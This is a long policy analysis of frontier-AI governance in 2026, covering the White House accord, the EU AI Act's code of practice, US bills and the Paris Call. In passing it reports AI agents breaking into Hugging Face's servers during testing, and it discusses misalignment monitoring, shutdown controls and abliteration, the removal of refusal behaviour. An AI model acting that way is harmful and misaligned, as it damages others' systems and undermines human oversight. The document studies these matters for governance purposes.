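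The problem is worse for AI because an evaluator needs continuing access to unreleased models, internal records and computing power, whereas a factory inspector mainly needs to get into the factory. The evaluator would depend on the company for this access even if someone else paid its fee, but a contract could fix the access in advance and forbid the company to reduce it after a bad report.

A workable version of the trial for AI might have the companies pay into a common fund. CAISI or the task force would choose the auditors and pay them from that fund, and a second evaluator would then repeat a few tests selected without warning. This would need no new science, but the companies would have to give up control over the choice of auditors, which they did not offer to do in September.

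### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signatories have gone further than the accord requires. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it would give six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

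The comparison to bank examiners makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is. A bank examiner works for the government and has a legal right to be in the bank, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them. The arrangement is still a large improvement on giving an evaluator a finished model for a week or two, because staff who can read internal discussions may notice a warning that managers have ignored, which no test of the model alone would reveal.

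METR has also shown that it will publish criticism. On 20 October it released a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

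A favourable conclusion that depends on the models being weak will stop holding as they improve. Under the accord, an auditor could confirm that all of Anthropic's controls operated as intended without addressing this problem, because METR's criticism is about whether the methods are good enough.

The review also shows how redaction can mislead readers. Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An evaluator that has to leave out details should at least be free to say, as METR did, that those details count against the company.

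In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agrees on the scope of its work with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. A delay matters because a critical report that appears three months late may describe a model that OpenAI has already replaced.

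With four assessors rather than one, a company that quietly restricts one assessor's access risks the other three commenting on it, and the assessors' findings can serve as rough checks on each other. But if each has a different scope, all four may miss a danger. METR's work with both companies helps in comparing them, and it also shows how few organisations can do these assessments.

"External audit" can therefore mean anything from a brief test to permanent access. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish these. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems with restricted access, close to the arrangement outside testers have usually had. At higher levels, auditors get more information and time and rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if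 the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues suggest level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

The accord doesn't specify a level, so even the least thorough audit would satisfy it. Adding a minimum level would be one of the simplest ways to strengthen it. Brundage and colleagues intend level 4 of the scale to be good enough to support a treaty, since a government that distrusts a rival's companies has to allow for deception. None of the arrangements at Anthropic or OpenAI comes close to that level. They may reassure an American customer, but the Chinese government would have little reason to trust an American non-profit that an American company had invited in and whose reports the company could redact.

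### The case for self-regulation

Defenders of the accord see it as a useful first version. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called the accord a start, and Zuckerberg said it was one the whole industry could accept. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, went much further and compared it to Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference that designed the post-war monetary system.

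The practical argument for the accord is that Washington would probably have done nothing otherwise, since Congress was at an impasse and the president opposed legislation. Six rival companies, including some whose leaders dislike each other, agreed within about a week to let outsiders check their controls. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard quickly as they learn which controls work, while a statute might keep a bad test in place for years.

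Critics doubt that companies can police themselves while racing each other. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, joked that the executives had agreed to "grading each other's homework". The arrangement is looser than Musk described, because each company hires its own auditor.

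Pascal is right that the accord does not affect the race. Liability would help with ordinary damage, but a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

The defenders' argument is strongest if the accord leads to firmer rules. The clause on future legislation makes that possible, and legislators would learn from a year of audits which checks are feasible. Yet the accord could also delay a law by making one seem unnecessary, a danger Shaffer and Pollack identified in soft rules generally. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to the year's safety failures, which suggests that delay is more likely.

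### When rivals set standards together

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. Such meetings carry a legal risk in the United States because the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and Trump's signature on the accord does not suspend the Act.

The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to. A shared method for testing hacking ability, or a common form for reporting incidents, is unlikely to cause trouble, because each company remains free to decide what to sell and when. An agreement that none of the six will release a model until all have passed a test is much riskier, since it limits what customers can buy. A safety motive may not make it lawful. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that barred members of an engineers' society from competing on price. The society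 had argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

This is unfortunate for a voluntary framework because, in the two-developer example, both companies do better if they agree to carry out a burdensome assessment than if they compete by skipping it. Delay is part of that burden, and a promise to share the delay is the part of their agreement most likely to attract a lawsuit.

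One such lawsuit came before the accord. On 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The case may fail, because similar public statements are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a contract would be. It can still make company lawyers nervous about discussing release dates at all.

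Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that safety work need not wait for one. Altman's position makes sense for sharing test methods and warnings, which companies can already do, but a joint pause would be much legally safer with official permission. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker to issue than an exemption, but it would not stop private customers from suing.

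An exemption could also protect agreements that keep out competitors. Large companies have used safety standards this way before. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product, and the Supreme Court allowed the plastic producer's antitrust claim to go ahead. Six large AI companies might similarly choose controls that they can easily afford but a small developer cannot. Desai warns that very expensive audits would shut out smaller firms.

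The companies may hold these discussions through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force will use the forum to communicate with the signatories. Publishing the draft standards and inviting smaller developers and outside evaluators to comment would make exclusion harder to hide. It would also give foreign governments a text to assess, which the White House has so far denied them for its pre-release review.

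## The EU code of practice, a voluntary code backed by law

The White House accord leaves any penalty to a future act of Congress, whereas the European Union passed a law before it issued its voluntary code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models. The code, published three weeks before those duties took effect, sets out one way to fulfil them.

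### An optional code for compulsory duties

The heaviest duties concern models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The companies that put these models on the market must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

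A company has these duties whether or not it signs the code, but signing makes it easier to prove that it meets them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory could carry out every measure and still break the law.

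The law also affected the bargaining over the code by giving companies a good reason to help produce one. Under one of the Act's explanatory clauses, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117*, the Commission could have written common rules itself if no adequate code had been ready in time. Companies that fail to reach an agreement in the two-developer example go back to skipping assessments, but in Brussels they would probably have faced rules written by officials.

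The Commission can still give the code more force by formally approving it for the whole EU. Companies that follow it would then be legally presumed to comply, according to Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholars. Companies could still use other methods, but they usually follow an approved standard because the alternatives cost more.

### Who wrote it

The World Internet Conference (2025) reported that 13 independent experts drafted the code. Nine of them led the work on its Safety and Security chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the wider process.

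AI companies, civil society groups and outside experts commented on successive drafts over nine months. The companies also had their own workshops, which the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists among the channels for feedback. This gave them more access than most participants, but they did not write the drafts. In contrast, Mark Zuckerberg himself circulated the first draft of the White House accord.

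### The risks and the limits

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of many people or of important decision-makers. They must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights.

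A fixed list of risks prevents a company from ignoring one it doubts. Cohere's own safety framework left out loss of control, but the company has since signed the code, so it would have to assess that risk for any model the chapter covers.

The code lets each company that signs decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The company defines its own "tiers" of risk and explains why they are suitable. The tiers must be measurable, at least one must be above what the model has reached, and the company must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risks are unacceptable, the company may not go ahead with the model until it has reduced them.

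This is close to the Seoul commitments, except that the company has to show its reasoning to a regulator. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives the company's full framework and a report on each model by the time the model is released. The report must justify the decision to proceed and include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, and officials can ask for more. A company can still set a lenient limit and pass its own test, but the AI Office will see what the limit is.

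The code is also stricter about comparisons with other models. A company can skip some steps if its new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the code was published. The company also needs detailed knowledge of it, including its weights if another developer made it, so a company can't use a rival's closed model simply because the rival released it first.

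The code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little by stealing such a model, but it means that each powerful open-weight release lowers the security required of other developers.

### Outside evaluators and incident reports

Each full assessment must include tests by independent external evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as a reference model or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days would count as such a search. A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception could become important, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model.

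The company chooses the evaluators, the weakness that the Gujarat trial exposed, but it must explain its choice to the AI Office. Evaluators must not depend on the company financially, and they should get enough access and time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which partly addresses the problem of companies choosing testers who stop early.

After release, the company must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for what they publish, or delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. The White House accord has no such protections for evaluators.

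The deadlines for reporting serious incidents start when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

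A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### Who signed and what refusal costs

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework by the time of SaferAI's study. The code requires it to write one for any model with systemic risk and give it to the AI Office, although it may only have to publish a summary.

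xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that companies that refuse to sign the code face closer supervision rather than a fine. They can expect more requests for information and must answer in more detail. This is a mild penalty for a company of Meta's size, but the code can work with mild penalties because Meta has to obey the Act whether or not it signs. Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, a company that stayed out had no duties.

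Signatories can also leave the code at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that leaves would have to prove its compliance with the law by other means, whereas an American company that withdraws from the White House accord would lose only its reputation for keeping promises.

### The powers in force since August 2026

The Act's duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Enforcement starts only in 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025 (SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025)). This delay matters little at the frontier because developers replace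 their best models quickly.

A company that breaks the Act's rules, refuses to hand over information or denies access to a model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

That is a large sum, but 3% of a year's turnover is about 11 days' revenue. If the Commission detected one violation in ten, the expected fine would be roughly one day's revenue. A company that expected a proper assessment to cost it more than that in lost sales could decide to risk the fine.

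Withdrawal may be a stronger threat than a fine. A company that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose 5% of its annual revenue if it were shut out of that market for three months. That is well over the maximum fine, and its European customers might not come back.

The European Commission prefers to start with discussion, so before using its powers, its AI Office goes over a company's practices with the company in what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". If the company voluntarily offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter without years in court.

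### Investigations and the research exemption

The first serious test came from the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

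Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It had not fined either company or accused either of breaking the law.

Some lawyers doubt that it could. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they are put on the market (Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Both incidents happened during tests. On this reading, the law does not apply to a model until a company puts it on the market, even if the model attacks someone else's servers during testing.

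People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act gives this view some support. It requires a company to notify the Commission while it is still developing one of the most advanced models, so it doesn't treat everything before release as private. The exemption also applies less clearly to a model already on the market, even when its developer uses it in a test. One of the models in the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased, but if another was already on the market, the Commission would have a stronger case over that one.

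The lawyers seem to have the stronger argument when nobody outside the company can use the model. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since researchers would struggle to experiment if every prototype had to meet the rules for a finished product. But its drafters were probably thinking of research that stays in the laboratory.

The code goes further than this reading of the law. Signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. If the lawyers are right, the pre-release commitments are as voluntary as those made in Seoul, and they cover the stage at which the most alarming incidents of 2026 took place. Their reading also gives some support to Meta's complaint that the code exceeds the Act.

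### Proposals for a legal backstop in the United States

American states have passed narrower laws, and Congress has a bill that would go further:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed in December 2025, with a planned start in January 2027 | Similar, but with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents |
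| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, dated July 2026 | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
| Microsoft's plan | Company proposal, December 2026 | Government tests before the release of the most advanced models |

SB 53 makes a company keep its own promises but lacks the EU's powers to test a model or order its withdrawal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would require a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

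The bill has a second check for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Government-licensed verifiers would assess whether these developers' safeguards were good enough, rather than only whether staff had followed them. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a reason to report bad news, whereas auditors in Gujarat had no such reason under the usual system.

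The bill's definition of "adequate" safeguards is a weak point. Safeguards qualify as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. A verifier might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of an attack that kills thousands of people. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, and a developer with very optimistic forecasts could justify a lot of risk.

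The main developers have also asked for federal law, but they disagree about how much power it should give the government. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined a plan that OpenAI published in June. The plan would require CAISI to test models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests overran a deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could stop or reverse the release of a model that failed testing.

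OpenAI's version would still give the public more information than a voluntary test if the results were published, but it would do little to restrain a company that disliked them. Khan also warns that OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws. If Congress did this before CAISI had working tests, SB 53 could lose its force with nothing effective to replace it.

In *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), Microsoft argues that government testing should be compulsory before release "at the true frontier". Governments would set standards and keep the final say on important decisions, while building on tests the industry already uses. Microsoft also wants legislators to create powers in advance to restrict dangerous models, including by limiting access to computing power.

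Microsoft's support for compulsory testing is notable because the company did not sign the White House accord, but it is also partly self-interested. A rule limited to the very best models would mainly affect competitors if Microsoft's own models were slightly behind, although Microsoft would bear some of the cost through its stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The case for law and its costs

The EU's experience so far supports the view that a voluntary framework works better with a law behind it. Meta could refuse to sign the code, but its legal duties still applied. When OpenAI and Anthropic sent too little information, officials could demand more. The lawmakers who accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments had no such power. But the EU has yet to show that it will use its strongest powers. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which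 the Commission quickly opened cases against several large companies but fined none of them in the first year.

A common objection to law is that it is slow to revise, and the Act's computing threshold is a good example. The drafters of the code's safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, most of them well short of the frontier. The Commission can raise the threshold. The code is easier to update than the Act because it requires "state-of-the-art" methods without specifying them. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, but companies have to sign each new version, so a stricter code could lose signatories.

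Christoph also warns that the EU could end up with paperwork that meets a legal requirement but reveals little about safety. This depends largely on who reads the reports, because legal powers are of limited use if the AI Office's staff cannot tell a careful evaluation from a careless one. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, 38 of them in its AI safety team. The chapter's drafters had called for a safety team of 100. They also noted that the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no law to enforce, recruits more successfully because it pays technical staff well and hires them quickly.

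Companies may respond to strict rules by keeping products out of Europe. In July 2024, Meta withheld a new model that could handle images as well as text and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, although the main dispute was over data protection. The law is meant to keep dangerous models off the market, but if a company withholds a model because the rules are unclear, Europeans lose a useful product and the rest of the world gets the same model without the EU's checks.

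The law also applies only to companies that offer a model in the EU, wherever they are based. The market is large enough that most leading developers will want to stay, and the results of an evaluation they carry out for the EU also apply to the same model in Brazil or Japan. But a company can switch on safeguards for European users alone, and a law in one market cannot stop someone from downloading open weights elsewhere.

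Enforcement against American companies also carries political risk. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law in 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face consequences. The Commission will have to consider that threat if it finds fault with OpenAI or Anthropic.

The detailed reports go to the AI Office in confidence, which limits what other governments can learn from the EU's system. The drafters want the office to bring what it learns into international discussions while protecting trade secrets. The office's own information may also be incomplete, because signatories may redact reports where national security law requires it. An American company might therefore have to withhold the results of the classified US review from the EU. Microsoft proposes that governments agree on compatible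 tests and accept each other's assessments where the methods are equivalent. They could do this without a common law, but each would need to know how the others had tested the model.

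## The Paris Call, signed by governments and companies together

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a joint declaration that aims to make assessments of frontier models comparable across countries without shared legislation. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace, and about 50 people took part in person or by video. The Paris Call is the most direct attempt so far at an international framework that governments and companies accept in a single text, since in Seoul the companies had agreed to one document and ministers to another.

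### From Evian to the Security Council

The Paris Call builds on several earlier meetings, including one at Evian in June 2026, where the G7 countries discussed AI with company executives. SecurityWeek reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, said afterwards that "the consensus was we need something". The heads of Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia were also there. All six companies later signed in Paris, which helps explain why a text on frontier models has so many small developers among its signatories. Meta's chief AI officer also attended the G7 meeting, but Meta did not sign.

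On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that France did not join them, but the Paris Call cites their appeal as part of its groundwork.

Two days later, France, as president of the UN Security Council that month, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke, as did Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and asked for international cooperation (BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)).

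Beyond cooperation, Bengio wanted governments to license frontier AI, and he rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The race is not a law of nature." Bengio is right that companies choose to race, but cooperation still matters because, as in the two-developer example, slowing down hurts a company much less if its rivals slow down too.

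The Security Council was unlikely to provide the agreement they needed. Its decisions can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. BNN Bloomberg described the two countries as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to market forces. The Trump administration's preference for voluntary arrangements at home is closer to the market view. France did not need either country's consent for a declaration that anyone could choose to sign.

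### Who signed

The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, and early press reports gave the same number. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but leaves out Sakana AI. Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026), a French journalist's account, describes a third list, published by the Élysée:

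| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November | Élysée list on 10 November, according to Technomedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Companies | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Civil society groups | 4 | None named | 7 |

The Canadian and Dutch lists of signatories both include Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The declaration stayed open to new signatories, which could explain why the number of governments rose. It does not explain why the Dutch list includes the UK and Japan when, according to Technomedia, the Élysée's list did not. The Dutch foreign ministry is probably the more reliable source. The UK's signature is important because its AI Security Institute tests unreleased models.

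The declaration's coverage is narrower than the number of companies suggests. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Hugging Face mainly hosts other developers' models. Only five of the ten companies (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) were among the 16 original Seoul signatories. The Seoul group also included developers from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but none of them is on the Canadian or Dutch list.

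Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. Google's absence is the most serious because its models compete directly with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. If the signatories ever agree to a test that delays their releases, Google could skip it and win customers while they wait. This is a small danger for now because the declaration requires so little delay. The more immediate loss is information, since the same weakness can exist in several companies' models and Google has made no promise in Paris to share what it finds.

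The EU's AI Act reduces the gap in Europe, where Google and Meta must assess their most capable models whether or not they sign anything. But the companies send their reports to the AI Office in confidence, so the reports would not give Canada or Sierra Leone the comparable results that the Paris Call is meant to produce.

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, though Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Without China, the declaration covers no Chinese developer, even those whose models anyone in a signatory country can download. Three of the most important companies that signed, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, are American, so they have made promises to foreign governments under a declaration that their own government did not sign.

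### Promises and intentions

The declaration mixes firm promises with much looser statements of intent, often in the same paragraph:

| | Promised | Intended or only recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Establish a common framework, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, create a public repository | Common standards and tools "would" support the framework, and the repository "could" include test results |
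| Responsibility | Comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Clarify in law who is accountable for large-scale damage |
| Developers' conduct | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and build shutdown mechanisms | Support independent evaluation "as appropriate" |
| Warnings | Share information, and offer whistleblowers confidential channels | Align how they classify incidents, and explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |

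The promises in the middle column vary in usefulness. Some, such as the shutdown mechanisms, describe something a company can build now, while others depend on standards or institutions that may not exist yet.

### A common framework for evaluation

The signatories want the common framework to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. This scope is broader than that of the American pre-release review, which bases its threshold on hacking ability. Unlike the EU's code of practice, the declaration does not name harmful manipulation. The signatories want to build on existing frameworks and expect the International Network, in which national institutes test models together, to help make results comparable.

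The promise to publish findings in a standard format could be the most valuable part of the declaration. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task one time in five. A company that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%, while one that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 89%, because the model fails all ten only 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). If both companies publish only the final percentage, the same model will look much more dangerous in the second report. A standard format that included the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the state of its safeguards would let readers correct for this.

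But the signatories promise to publish only "non-sensitive" findings, and each of them apparently decides what is sensitive. This could bias the public repository toward reassuring results. A developer can publish with little worry that its model failed to help a novice with a dangerous virus. If the model succeeds, the details are sensitive and the developer has a good reason to withhold them, so readers of the repository might never learn about the result.

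The signatories could largely solve this by listing every test they run, including those with secret results. A reader would then see, for example, that a company had published the results of nine of its twelve biological tests. Another government could ask about the other three, although withholding those results would not prove that the model was dangerous.

### Standards that vary by country

The declaration's strongest wording is on responsibility, where the signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", throughout a model's life and with independent evaluation. How much this requires depends on which standards each country's authorities have adopted. The promise adds little in France, where the main developers already have to obey the EU's AI Act, and signatories in a country without a standard have nothing to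 comply with.

The clause probably made the declaration easier to sign, because no government had to accept another's rules. Under it, a company could also keep its promise in two countries with very different standards. The declaration sets no minimum standard and has no procedure for handling conflicts between authorities.

The word "recognized" may be useful because Sierra Leone could recognise a British or European standard instead of hiring specialists to write its own. A developer could then use one assessment in several countries. But a government eager for investment could also recognise a weak standard written by the companies themselves.

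The US government has not signed the Paris Call, and it has kept its own framework for reviewing models private. Some observers fear that this framework restricts what companies may tell foreign governments. If it does, an American developer could have promised disclosure under the Call and secrecy to the US government. It would almost certainly put its commitment to the US government first and treat the results as sensitive.

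The governments also recognise that laws should clarify who is accountable when an AI system causes large-scale damage across borders. For example, a model trained in California might run on servers in Finland and disable a hospital in Norway. The victims would need to know which country's courts could hear the case and whether the developer, the server's owner or the user had to pay. The governments say that settling such questions would protect the people harmed and give companies legal certainty, but they do not promise to pass any law.

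### What developers can be held to

The promise to disclose a model's capabilities, limitations and known risks is fairly clear. It might have helped the critics of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, who had only the vaguer Seoul text to quote. But the declaration doesn't specify when a company must disclose these things or to whom, so a company could still release a model months before publishing its report. Limiting the promise to "known" risks also gives developers an incentive to test less, since they would then know of fewer risks to disclose.

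The commitment to outside evaluation is much weaker. Developers will support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that now gives outsiders a week with a finished model could keep doing that and cite it as existing practice. Technomedia notes that the declaration leaves open how independent experts will get access. The clause requires nothing new of Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have evaluators working inside the company.

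The shutdown commitment is more specific. Developers promise mechanisms to restrict, pause or stop the models they control, "including during training and internal use". This covers the period before release, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack and counted about 17,600 actions over five days, or roughly one every 25 seconds. A shutdown mechanism can stop such an attack only after somebody notices it. If a developer took an hour to notice, the agents would already have taken almost 150 actions at that rate.

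The promise also concerns the ability to stop a model, not when a developer must stop it. A company could keep the promise by building a reliable off switch, even if it didn't use the switch when its model crossed a dangerous threshold. In Seoul, companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risk below their own threshold. The two promises are complementary, because a company needs working controls to carry out the earlier one.

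A developer can't shut down copies of a model once others have downloaded its weights. The declaration mentions one related danger, abliteration, which means finding and removing the internal pattern that makes a model refuse requests. Developers "acknowledge" the risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open weights. They promise no particular safeguard, which is unsurprising given that Mistral and Hugging Face signed the text. Nobody can reliably prevent such changes, but the signatories could at least have promised to test how dangerous their models become after them.

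Companies recognise the importance of monitoring new capabilities in real time, rigorous red-teaming and protecting researchers who report problems. They commit to "working on" a structure with adequate resources and independent oversight. The White House accord is more concrete on internal governance, with four layers of control. Microsoft did not sign that accord and has accepted only the Paris Call's looser commitments.

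### Early warning

Under the third commitment, the signatories promise information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They describe rapid alerts as "essential" and want them to build on existing arrangements for responding to cyberattacks. This is sensible, because many countries already have teams that take urgent calls about hacking, even at night, and know how to protect confidential reports.

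The details are much more tentative. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones, including early signs of danger. They also recognize the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it could cover. A government could hold one meeting, decide no mechanism was needed, and still comply with the declaration.

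The Paris Call doesn't define "timely" either, so a signatory could consider three weeks timely. The EU's code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, while the American task force wants companies to report certain incidents at once. Adopting the shortest existing deadline and a single form would be easy for companies that already report in Europe, and would spare their staff from writing several versions of the same report during an emergency.

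Less than a month after signing the Paris Call, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned of weaknesses in widely used cryptography. They had already warned the US government, which passed the warning to the British government. An effective system under the Paris Call would also have to get such warnings to countries such as Bahrain or Sierra Leone, which cannot count on the US government to inform them.

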